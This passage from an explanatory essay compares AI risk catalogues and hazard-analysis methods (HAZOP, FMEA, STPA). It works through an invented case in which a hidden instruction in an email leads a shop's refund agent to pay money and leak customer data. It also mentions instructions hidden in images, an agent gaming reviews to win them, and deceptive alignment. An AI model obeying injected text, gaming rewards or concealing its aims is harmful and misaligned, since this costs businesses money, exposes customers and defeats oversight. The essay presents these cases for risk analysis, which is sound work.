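Someone looking for new failure modes can therefore expect to see the broad outline quickly but to find the unusual cases slowly. The study probably understates the difficulty, because it measured coverage only against labels from the same 3,211 runs and so couldn't count any failure that didn't occur in them.

### Causes outside the model

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 catalogue by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, uses the broadest notion of cause. It lists risk sources, which it places earlier than harm in the causal chain. A risk source can be a technical flaw, something a user or company did or failed to do, or an inadequate safety measure. A misleading test therefore belongs in the catalogue along with the fault it fails to detect.

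Most of the headings follow a model from development through evaluation to deployment, but others cover attacks, agency and cybersecurity. The last heading, on the impacts of AI, includes weapons, bias and privacy, which are applications and harms. Gipiškis and colleagues say that the headings are only a search aid, and that readers should choose whatever taxonomy suits them.

Gipiškis and colleagues propose a classification in an appendix that lists harms separately from features of risk sources. The features are intent, whether a human or an AI acted, the stage at which the risk emerged, whether it came from a capability or a technical failure, and whether the failure was isolated or arose from the whole system. The last distinction comes from the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems can fail through the interaction of their parts. Their example of a failure of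 the whole system is the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief stock-market collapse. Trading algorithms contributed to it by reacting to one another, although each was working as intended.

Chin expanded this approach to seven dimensions, including whether several agents are involved and whether harm spreads to outsiders. Chin uses the dimensions to find measures that apply to many risks, and adds step-by-step pathways from hazard to harm to find measures for a particular scenario. The dimensions and pathways complement each other because a label such as "multi-agent" suggests a type of remedy but not the step at which to apply it.

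### When "misalignment" names a result

"Misalignment" appears in several of these catalogues with different meanings. DeepMind defines it as an area of risk in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Cemri and colleagues call agents misaligned when they fail to work together properly. Bryan and colleagues list "agent misalignment" as an effect rather than as one of their 27 failure modes. They use the term for an agent that pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, whether because of poor training data or an attack.

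In this last sense, misalignment is a result. If the refund agent drops its task and works for the stranger, calling it misaligned is correct but only restates that it did something the shop did not want. The mechanism is prompt injection. Another agent might start paying unjustified refunds because its training rewarded it for satisfied customers. That agent would be misaligned too, but screening emails would not help.

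DeepMind's definition is more informative because it requires the system to know about the harm. If an agent unknowingly overloads a power line, giving it the maintenance records might solve the problem. If it already has them, more information won't help, and its operators should consider whether it might also hide what it is doing. Misalignment can therefore explain failures at the level of behavioural tendencies.

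The label "misalignment" doesn't identify a training cause. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly in defining it, covering a model with a learned, "instinctive" bias as well as one whose training convinced it that its developer was wrong and a harmful action was good. The two cases might call for different changes to training. A cataloguer could reasonably keep "misalignment" as a broad heading, but a useful entry would also have to include its cause.

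### How far fixes and entries carry over

The main reason to sort by mechanism is that one fix might work for many applications. Amodei and colleagues make this case for side effects. A designer could penalise a cleaning robot for knocking over a vase, but the robot could damage countless other things, and each new task would need its own list of penalties. A painting robot shouldn't knock over furniture either, so a general way to discourage side effects might work for both.

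Preventing a robot from making unwanted changes to a room could be hard. The simplest method is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states, but the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better method compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The paper proposes these methods as research directions and does not demonstrate that a fix will transfer.

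Ordinary security controls are a more practical example. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent a unique identity, so that engineers can limit what each agent may do and trace every action to the agent that took it. This helps against impersonation, wrong permissions and poor transparency, whether the agent works in a shop or a hospital.

An entry might also apply to uses that nobody had in mind when it was written. In 2016, "reward hacking" described the behaviour of an imaginary cleaning robot, and eight years later Gipiškis and colleagues still used the term in a catalogue for general-purpose AI. This is weak evidence, however, because the term's meaning could have changed.

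*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a better test by comparing Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, which came from agent teams that share a workspace, with failures among agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some modes occur in both settings, and some become more acute in the new one. Others change their meaning, because an act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another. The new setting also has failure modes with no earlier counterpart. Three of the original 14 modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and resetting the conversation) no longer arise, because they depend on a shared process that the separate agents don't have.

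The two settings differed in how engineers had connected the agents and whom the agents served, rather than in industry. This suggests that entries for mechanisms transfer well between applications that use the same design, but less well between designs. A catalogue sorted by application can go out of date when people find a new use for an old system, and one sorted by mechanism when engineers build a new kind of system, even for an old use.

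Microsoft's 2026 revision gives the example of agents that operate ordinary screens by clicking and typing, which had moved from research into commercial products. Attackers can hide instructions for these agents in images or in text too small for people to read. Microsoft says this attack had no meaningful precedent in its first version. It exploits a familiar weakness, treating outside content as an instruction, but a shop that screens only the text of its emails would miss the hidden instructions.

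### Unknown and disputed causes

A serious objection to this index is that the mechanism may be unknown. Developers can inspect the numbers inside a neural network, but they often can't tell which of them produced a failure or what in training put them there. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* says that the type of technical failure can be hard to establish for this reason, and that several factors often combine. Sometimes it is even unclear whether an output shows a capability or a failure. For example, a model might write something false because it is good at writing fiction or because it gets facts wrong.

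People and AI systems also disagree about causes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, notes that failed runs often finish without an error signal. When three additional AI models judged the same results, they did not always agree on the detailed type of failure. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two of three failures clearly matched Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. The third, in which agents seeking consensus were drawn towards a midpoint, did not fit any single entry.

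Some of this disagreement is avoidable. The *MAESTRO* judges saw only the final answers and the correct ones, while Cemri and colleagues' annotators, who agreed much more often, had the full traces. A cataloguer can also record a cause at whatever level the evidence supports. A trace may show that an agent followed an instruction in an email long before anyone can say what in its training made it do so, and knowing that much is enough for the shop to start screening emails.

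Two failures with different training causes can look the same from outside, and a cataloguer who records only the behaviour will put them under one label. The cataloguer might then miss a new mechanism until a fix that worked for one failure doesn't work for the other.

### Severity and specialist language

A list of mechanisms doesn't show which entries matter most. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) observes that Yampolskiy's scheme covers pathways to danger regardless of how likely they are or how much damage they would do. Yampolskiy's grid gives design mistakes the same space as cosmic rays, which he acknowledges are very unlikely to turn a system dangerous. Gipiškis and colleagues also decline to rank their risk sources, and leave companies to analyse their own situations.

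They have a good reason, since severity depends so much on the use. Shah and colleagues account for severity before they sort, by limiting their plan to harms that could significantly damage humanity. They then set mistakes aside, partly because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. This works for a developer with a narrow purpose, but a hospital with the same priorities would neglect mistakes, which probably cause most of its problems.

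The entries can also be hard for non-specialists to use. A shop owner knows what "customer service" means but not "agent flow manipulation" or "distributional shift". To help, Gipiškis and colleagues write their descriptions in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook, and Bryan and colleagues give each failure mode a sample scenario and say where in a system it is likely to occur.

The shop owner may do better to start with Microsoft's list of five abilities than with the names of the failures. Most owners can find out whether an agent remembers earlier conversations, works with other agents or can spend money, and then ask an engineer about the entries on those abilities. They will still need the engineer to tell them whether a customer's email can change the agent's memory.

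## Why do popular catalogues count the same failure more than once?

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines 74 lists of AI risks. It had about 770 entries when it opened in August 2024, 1,612 in its 2025 version and 1,725 in the version published in 2026. Many entries describe the same failure as another entry, largely because of how Slattery and colleagues, who built the Repository, collected them. Readers often take the entries for separate risks. OODAloop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* described the first version as containing "more than 700 unique risks", and Slattery and colleagues themselves refer at one point to "1,725 distinct risks".

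### How the Repository grew

Slattery and colleagues searched for documents that classify AI risks and found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, stopping when machine-learning software indicated that the rest were unlikely to include anything relevant. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations from experts brought the total to 65 by April 2025 and 74 by that December. The team left out documents about a single sector, region or kind of risk, so a catalogue of medical AI failures would not have qualified.

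One researcher copied each category and subcategory from each document as a separate entry, in the original wording, and another researcher then labelled it. The team wanted to record how other people describe AI risks, so it did not merge entries that meant the same thing.

The number of entries depends on how finely each document divides its subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 categories and nine others added that December contributed about 200, though the April frameworks probably didn't describe three times as many failures.

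### The Domain Taxonomy and the Causal Taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues label the entries using two taxonomies. One, the Domain Taxonomy, is meant to sort entries by effect. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | Share of coded entries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Exposure to toxic content | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% |
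| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% |

The Causal Taxonomy, which the team adapted from Yampolskiy's grid, gives each entry three labels:

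- **Entity:** a human, an AI system or "other" caused the risk.
- **Intent:** the outcome was intentional, unintentional or "other".
- **Timing:** the risk arose before deployment, after deployment or "other".

These labels record who acted, whether they meant to and when, but not the mechanism of the failure. In the 2025 version, the most common combination was an intentional human act after deployment, with 18% of entries. That combination covers both a person who hides an instruction in an email to a shop's agent and a person who asks a chatbot to write malware, although the two failures have different explanations and need different fixes.

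The coders first tried to record causes. Slattery and colleagues report that "cause" was too broad to apply, and that in practice the coders mostly noted who had acted. They renamed the label "actor", and then "entity" after a reviewer pointed out that a gun used to kill someone is not an actor.

The coders followed the wording of their sources, so phrasing could determine whom or what they blamed for a risk. For example, if a document held developers responsible for bias but described the risk with words such as "the model generates", the coders attributed the risk to AI.

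In the 2026 version, the team could code 1,480 entries (86%) with the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) with the Domain Taxonomy. Most of the others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. For instance, one source had a category called "governance - regulation" but did not explain how regulation was a risk.

A failure can count more than once in the Repository's statistics because it can have several entries, even though each entry counts only once. Coders put an entry that fits several domains under the most relevant one, so they have to choose whether AI-generated disinformation belongs under misinformation or malicious actors. In the Causal Taxonomy, they put an entry that fits several levels, such as both before and after deployment, under "other".

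### Headings and subheadings

Slattery and colleagues extracted categories, such as "privacy risks", and subcategories, such as "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Leaking sensitive information is a privacy risk, so a total that includes both entries counts it twice.

The 2022 catalogue by Weidinger and colleagues, which was the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy, has six areas and 20 subcategories. Counting both levels turns 20 risks into 26 entries, an increase of 30%. A third level makes the problem worse. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) presents a catalogue that the auditing firm Eticas developed from its own work. It has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Counting every level would give 101 entries, but 70 is the more meaningful number because Eticas designs its tests for the subcategories.

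This kind of double counting is the easiest to reduce, because one can count only the lowest-level categories in each document. Some would remain because some documents have only broad categories. For example, one document's "privacy risks" would still be counted separately from another's "leaking sensitive information".

### Several stages of one failure

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most catalogues conflate risks, mechanisms and causes. They define a risk as an abstract harm, a mechanism as the concrete way that harm surfaces, and a cause as something earlier in the causal chain, such as unrepresentative training data. Their "mechanism" is broader than "failure mechanism" as defined earlier, because it includes both dataset bias, which helps explain a failure, and accessibility barriers, which are closer to a failure mode.

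The Repository lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side, but all three could be part of the same failure. Suppose an all-male team builds a hiring tool and doesn't notice that most of its training data comes from men's careers. The tool learns from that data and rejects qualified women, so this one failure matches all three entries.

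Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that the database does not separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained AI, from terminal risks, such as an AI causing harm.

A customer service case has even more stages. According to Digital Today, the IBM executive Suja Viswesan described an agent that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Future Humanism gives a fuller account, in which a customer talked the agent into an improper refund and then left a good public review. The agent had been trained to value good reviews, so it began granting more improper refunds to get more good reviews. Both accounts are second-hand, but the sequence is plausible. If a catalogue had separate entries for manipulation by users, badly specified goals, unauthorised payments and financial loss, this case would match all four.

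The four entries are misleading only if someone counts them as separate failures. All four are worth keeping because each stage has a different possible remedy. The company could make the agent harder to persuade, stop rewarding it for reviews, cap its payments or insure against the loss.

### One risk under several names

Different catalogues often have different names for the same risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched their entry for leaks of personally identifiable information (PII) to seven outside frameworks.

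| Framework | Where the risk appears | Match with the Eticas entry |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a standard with controls for AI agents | Prevent PII leakage | Exact |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The subdomain on compromised privacy | Exact |
| AIR 2024, drawn from regulations and company policies | A clause on PII | Exact |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Revealing personal information in output | Exact |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Data privacy | Close |
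| Data Privacy Vocabulary of the web standards body W3C | Unauthorised data disclosure | Close |
| EU AI Act | Attacks on confidentiality | Narrower |

Pooling the seven would produce seven entries for roughly one risk. A strict cataloguer would merge only the four exact matches. The Repository draws on both the IBM and NIST documents, so its total probably includes some of this duplication.

Some repetition occurs because the same researchers wrote several of the papers. The Repository includes papers by Weidinger and colleagues from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 of the 24 subdomains. A risk's appearance in both doesn't mean that two independent teams noticed it.

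Merging entries by name would not solve the problem, because frameworks also use the same word, such as "privacy", for different risks. Merging by harm can also combine different failures. Eticas treats leaking sensitive information as one risk but records four mechanisms for it, two of which it has turned into tests. In disclosure, the model reveals personal data that someone entered while using it, while in memorisation it reproduces personal data from its training. A shop could reduce disclosure by limiting which records its agent can see, but this would not affect data the model learned in training. The two are therefore separate failure mechanisms, even though the victim's complaint might be identical.

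Disclosure and memorisation also need different severity thresholds. Eticas gives disclosure its worst score when a model leaks the data in at least 60% of trials, but the threshold for memorisation is 30%, because the user doesn't know that the data is at risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues applied the disclosure scale to published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of disclosure, in 51% when it contained one, and in 84% when it contained three. A single "data leak" entry with one score would hide both the difference between the mechanisms and the effect of the examples.

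### Mixed indexes at one level

Gipiškis and colleagues noted that the Domain Taxonomy includes system failures among its effects. Its domain "Malicious actors and misuse" depends on who acts. A failure that involves a criminal, a faulty system and a victim can therefore fit three domains.

The subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, all of which also appear under malicious actors. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a risk taxonomy from Reddit comments. When its categories were compared with MIT's, those for cybersecurity vulnerabilities and AI-assisted malware matched both "dangerous capabilities" and "security vulnerabilities and attacks".

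Other catalogues have the same problem. IBM's atlas sorts risks by where they originate, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* lists the atlas's headings as training data, inference, output, non-technical and agentic. An agent that reveals a customer's address in a reply could go under "output" or "agentic".

The Eticas taxonomy also mixes different kinds of category at its top level. Environmental impact is a harm, governance is an organisational cause, and agentic AI is a kind of system. The refund incident could fit "Privacy and Confidentiality", "Security and Misuse" and "Agentic AI". Galdon Clavell and colleagues concede that their structure reflects the audits they have done and is not "a neutral partition of the risk space". They separate risks from mechanisms at lower levels, but Eticas publishes the mechanisms only for a few worked examples, so outsiders can't check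 how well this works in the rest of the catalogue.

### Filing the refund incident

In the invented refund incident, a stranger's email tricked a shop's agent into paying $180 and revealing another customer's details. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, currently defines at least six categories that could fit this incident.

| Subdomain | Why the incident belongs there | Fit |
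|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The email exploited a weakness in the agent | Clear |
| Compromise of privacy | A stranger received a customer's name, address and purchases | Clear |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | The sender used the agent to get money dishonestly | Clear |
| Lack of capability or robustness | The agent failed when it received hostile input | Clear |
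| Overreliance and unsafe use | The shop trusted the agent to pay refunds without review | Arguable |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | The agent acted against the shop's goals, though the new goal was the stranger's | Arguable |

The six subdomains belong to four of the seven domains. If a single document described this failure under one heading, the Repository would have one entry for it, probably under security attacks. It could have four entries if four documents each named the failure after a different aspect, and eight if each document also had a broader heading above that name, such as "security risks".

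None of the 24 subdomains is specifically about a business losing money. Fraud covers the $180 loss only because the sender was dishonest. If the agent had paid the wrong customer by accident, the loss would have to go under a heading such as "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the failure but not the harm. A catalogue can therefore have six places to file an incident and still have no obvious place for part of the damage.

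The choice of subdomain can also affect who appears to be responsible. In the 2025 version, the coders identified humans as the cause in 77% of the entries on security attacks, but AI as the cause in 66% of the entries on lack of robustness. The refund incident could reasonably be placed in either subdomain.

### Adding overlapping probabilities

Duplicates are more harmful when someone adds entries together. Suppose the shop copies two entries into its risk register and estimates how likely each is in the next year. The numbers in this example are invented.

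- *A*, an email tricks the agent: 10%
- *B*, a customer's data leaks: 12%
- *A* and *B* both happen: 9%, because tricking the agent is the most likely way to get the data

The probability that at least one of them happens is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 10% + 12% − 9% = 13%

A manager who added the two entries would get 22%, which is about 70% too high. The error grows as the entries overlap more. If the register listed the same event under four names, each with a probability of 10%, the sum would be 40%, but the real probability would still be 10%.

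Adding the probabilities is much less misleading when the entries are unrelated. If *A* and *B* were independent, the probability of both happening would be only 10% × 12% = 1.2%, so the probability of at least one happening would be 20.8%, close to the sum of 22%.

Double counting in a long register is hard to correct because one has to know how much the entries overlap. The Repository's 1,725 entries form almost 1.5 million pairs, and larger groups can overlap too. Slattery and colleagues did not record the risks' likelihood, severity or interactions, and they did not calculate a total risk. The double counting would come from a company that treated the entries as separate, scored each one and added up the scores.

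### What the percentages measure

The Repository's percentages reflect which risks the documents cover and how finely they divide them. Misinformation has 4% of the coded entries and AI system safety has 26%, but this doesn't mean misinformation is less likely or less harmful.

Toxic content accounts for more entries than cyberattacks and weapons (8% against 5%), even though fewer documents mention it (33% against 57%). This is most likely because some documents split toxic content into many types, such as hate speech, violence and pornography.

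The percentages can also change when the team adds documents, even if AI systems are no less responsible for the risks. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the team attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans in the first version. By the 2025 version, after the team had added 22 documents, the figures were 41% and 39%.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks caused by humans through training requirements and those caused by AI through technical standards. The labels could help regulators find each kind of risk, but the share of risks in each group is a poor guide to how much effort it deserves. Slattery and colleagues note that the right balance between risks before and after deployment would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative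 refers people who want to know which risks matter most to a separate survey of experts, and keeps a database of reported incidents for those interested in past harms.

### Overlap in a catalogue for searching

One can reply that repeated entries don't matter if people use the catalogue to look things up. A tester might search for "prompt injection" and a lawyer for "privacy breach", and both should find the refund agent's failure. If an editor merged the entries under one name, the tester or the lawyer might miss it. The entries can also contain different details. Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept that a review of other people's frameworks will repeat itself and mix levels, and they call this "the cost of comprehensiveness" rather than a flaw. Slattery and colleagues likewise present the Repository as a catalogue, not as an argument about which risks are most important.

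The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that lets researchers choose a domain and see its risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. Someone using it loses little time by reading two similar entries, which is a good defence of the duplicates.

The defence is weaker for the rule that each entry goes into a single domain. A lawyer browsing the privacy entries won't see one that a coder filed under security, although a text search might find it. The rule makes entries easier to count, but the Repository also keeps duplicates, which help with searching and make the counts less reliable.

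Duplicates also make it harder to find new failures, because a new entry may describe a mechanism the catalogue already has. The December 2025 update added about 200 categories, but readers can't tell from that figure how many describe new mechanisms. Chin's framework, one of the nine added, gives cyberattacks and chemical weapons as examples, and the Repository already had a subdomain for both. To find any new mechanisms, someone would have to compare the additions with about 1,600 older entries, and the Causal Taxonomy would be little help because it doesn't record mechanisms.

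## How do engineers look for hazards that nobody has listed?

A catalogue contains only failures that someone has already described, however its editors sort it. Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft face the same limitation, because a new design can fail in ways that no earlier one has. Their simplest tool is a checklist of known hazards, which helps them remember what others have learned as they review a design. To find unlisted hazards, they use methods that generate questions from a description of the system.

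The shop's refund agent followed an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. A checklist would have helped only if it included prompt injection, which someone would have had to see or imagine first. Without such a list, an engineer could still look at the step where the agent reads an email to find out what the customer wants, and ask what else the agent might take from the text. The engineer could ask this without having heard of prompt injection, but answering it requires some understanding of how language models process text.

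Checklists remain useful early in a project, when engineers have little information, and later if a less detailed analysis is enough, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). This standard covers HAZOP, a question-generating method that needs a more detailed description of the system than a checklist does but reveals more about the system's weaknesses.

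HAZOP and two other methods, FMEA and STPA, are easiest to compare on the same system. The shop's refund service has five steps: the agent reads an email, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund, orders the payment and replies. A separate payment system sends the money and blocks any single refund over $200 unless a person has approved it. A manager writes the agent's instructions and can withdraw its permission to pay refunds. The analyses below are invented examples, written with prior knowledge of prompt injection, so they illustrate the methods but do not test them.

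### HAZOP: departures from the design intent

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the British chemical company ICI. According to OilfieldWiki's *Hazard and operability study*, a team of three met three days a week for four months in 1963 to go over the plans for a phenol plant. They began with critical examination, in which a team asks for alternatives to the design, but switched to looking for deviations from it. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the work to 1964 and says ICI needed it because the company was scaling up its plants rapidly and running into trouble. One plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up.

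ICI tested the full method on a boiler plant in 1968, and the first published guide followed in 1977. According to Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, HAZOP became standard after a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people.

A team of specialists carries out the study under a trained leader:

1. The team divides the system into parts. A part can be a piece of equipment, a step in a procedure or even a clause in a contract, as long as the team can say what it is for.
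2. For each part, the team states the design intent, or what the part should do.
3. The team chooses properties of the part to examine, such as the temperature in a pipe or the data passing through a program.
4. It combines each property with a set of guide words, which are prompts such as "no" or "more". Each combination suggests a possible deviation from the design intent.
5. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes and consequences, notes any existing safeguards and recommends changes where it can.

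Mocellin and colleagues give eleven guide words, with examples from the process industry.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The part achieves none of its purpose | No flow |
| More, less | The quantity is too high or too low | Higher temperature, lower flow |
| Part of | The part achieves only some of its purpose | Only some of the fluid moves |
| As well as | Something extra happens too | Impurities in the fluid |
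| Reverse | The opposite happens | Fluid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The wrong material moves |
| Early, late | The clock time is wrong | A step starts late |
| Before, after | The order is wrong | Mixing comes before heating |

The guide word "as well as" prompts people to think of hazards without naming any. IEC calls the resulting deviations "triggering devices" for the team's imagination. In 1984, for instance, a HAZOP team examined plans for drilling from the Clyde oil platform. According to Crawley, the guide word led the team to see that erosion at the bends could damage a device for venting gas. The platform got a simpler design as a result.

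The method also works on office procedures. Pitt (1994), in *Hazard and Operability Studies*, argued that people could easily adapt its principles to business procedures in order to detect financial hazards, which is close to what the shop needs. A HAZOP of the refund service might include these rows:

| Step and design intent | Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
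| Read the email: find the customer's complaint | As well as: the agent also picks up an instruction | The model processes all text in the same way | Unjustified refund; leaked address |
| Read the email: find the customer's complaint | Part of: the agent misses a last line saying that the parcel has arrived | Software cuts off long emails | Refund for goods the customer has |
| Order the payment: return what the shop owes | More: the agent pays several refunds for one order, each under $200 | The limit applies to each payment, not to the total | The shop pays back more than the order cost |
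| Reply: tell customers about their own orders | Other than: the reply describes someone else's order | The agent doesn't check who placed the order | Privacy breach |

Some combinations are meaningless. "Reverse" applied to a refund would mean the agent charges the customer, which can't happen if the agent has no way to take payments. Crawley recalls that teams in the 1980s tended to apply every guide word anyway, and were so used to this that they often objected when a combination was left out for good reason. Later guidance recommends that the leader prepare a grid of realistic combinations in advance. This saves effort but carries some risk, because the leader has to decide which combinations are unrealistic before the specialists have discussed them.

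The results also depend heavily on the team. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes and that the leader should then stop, even halfway through a part. Mocellin and colleagues say that HAZOP relies on rules of thumb, and that its formal structure can mislead people into thinking they have covered everything.

### FMEA: how each component can fail

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components or functions and ask how each could fail. In *75 Years of FMEAs*, Barsalou (2024) dates the method to 1949 but finds that accounts of its origin disagree. Some credit Ford with inventing it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were using it before then. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two earlier military standards, one of them for ships.

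The engineers record each failure mode, its possible causes and its effects on the rest of the system. The Department of Defense also tells them to identify single failure points, which are components whose failure alone would make the system fail, and to rank failures by the severity of their effects. In healthcare, teams usually analyze a procedure. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* lists steps for this in which the team first draws a flowchart and then looks for failures in it.

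For the refund service, the table might begin like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Follows an instruction in an email | Training didn't teach it to tell reliably whose instructions it has | Unjustified refund; leaked address |
| Order database | Supplies an out-of-date record | The overnight update failed | The agent repeats a refund that a member of staff has already paid |
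| Payment system | Pays but sends no confirmation | The network connection dropped | The agent tries again, and the customer receives two refunds |

Many teams then give each failure a risk priority number (RPN) to decide which to deal with first. They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A high detection rating is bad, because it means that the team is unlikely to notice the failure in time. The scales in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to fairness in exams, attach a word to every rating. On those scales, the shop might rate the hidden instruction as "major" in severity (7) and "medium" in occurrence (6). Since nobody reviews refunds under $200, it might rate the chance of detection as "very slight" (8):

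RPN = severity × occurrence × detection = 7 × 6 × 8 = 336

The highest possible number is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The shop would compare 336 with the numbers for its other failures and address the highest first.

The multiplication isn't valid, because it treats the distances between ratings as meaningful. The ratings are ordinal, which means they only put things in order. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who rates patients' improvement from 1 to 5. A patient with a 4 has improved more than one with a 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 1 to 3 may not equal the step from 2 to 4.

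The choice of rating numbers can change which failure ranks first. Suppose the agent also tends to quote delivery dates that are a day out. The shop rates this failure as "minor" (4), "almost certain" to occur (10) and with only a "remote" chance of detection (9), so its risk priority number (RPN) is 4 × 10 × 9 = 360. The hidden instruction can cost $180 and reveal a stranger's address, but it ranks lower because its RPN is 7 × 6 × 8 = 336. The 7 for "major" is only a convention, and 7.9 would still lie between "significant" at 6 and "extreme" at 8. With that value, the hidden instruction would score 7.9 × 6 × 8 ≈ 379 and rank first, although neither failure has changed.

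The numbers are also less precise than they look. Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and they are unevenly spaced. The four highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800.

The car industry has moved away from multiplying the three ratings. A handbook from the US and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA tells engineers to look up the ratings together in a table of priorities. Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator* explains that this prevents a high severity from being "multiplied away" by low ratings for the other two. The objection applies only to the ranking, because a team can list components and their failures without an RPN, and this list is the part that helps to find new hazards.

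FMEA has no equivalent of guide words, so engineers have to come up with the failure modes themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for AI. The component is the process that trains a model to behave as its developer wants, and the failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the intended goals. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The example is useful, but its failure mode comes from existing work on AI safety. Engineers who had never heard of deceptive alignment would have had to work from only the component's name and the question of how it might fail.

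### STPA: actions that are unsafe in context

Accidents can also happen when every component works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on STPA, describe how rental cars stopped a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the parked cars, and nobody could drive them off at the other end. The devices worked as designed, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

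Nancy Leveson developed STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, in response to such accidents. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), she argues that every method of searching for hazards relies on assumptions about how accidents happen, and that these assumptions determine which accidents people can find. Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure or deviation leads directly to the next. STPA treats safety as a control problem, drawing on theories that engineers developed after the Second World War for systems whose parts affect each other indirectly. It has four steps.

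**Engineers name the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of sensitive information or dissatisfied customers. This definition covers the disclosed address, which ISO/IEC's definition of harm leaves out. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out components and causes, because naming them this early makes other causes easier to overlook. The shop might list three hazards: it pays money it doesn't owe, it keeps money it does owe, and it shows personal details to the wrong person.

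Engineers draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Arrows pointing down represent control actions, such as commands, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the situation. In the shop, the manager directs the agent and the agent directs the payment system. The payment system confirms each payment to the agent, but the manager gets no feedback about refunds under $200. The manager could stop an agent that was giving money away through these refunds, but wouldn't know it was happening. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose such flaws.

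**Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- Not giving the command is unsafe if the aircraft has just landed.
- Giving it is unsafe during a normal take-off.
- Giving it at the wrong time is unsafe, for example too long after touchdown.
- Applying it for the wrong duration is unsafe, for example if the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed down enough.

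The analyst explains how each unsafe action could come about. The causes might include a wrong process model, missing feedback, a poor design or a broken component. The analyst also looks for cases where a controller gives the right command but the system doesn't carry it out.

The step on unsafe control actions could produce these rows for the shop:

| Control action | How it is unsafe | Context | Hazard |
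|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders a refund | Not given | The courier has lost the parcel | The shop keeps money it owes |
| Agent orders a refund | Given | The shop owes nothing | The shop pays money it doesn't owe |
| Agent orders a refund | Mistimed (too early) | The courier is still looking for the parcel, which later arrives | The shop pays money it doesn't owe |
| Manager permits the agent to pay refunds | Wrong duration (too long) | A stranger has begun to exploit the agent | The shop pays money it doesn't owe |

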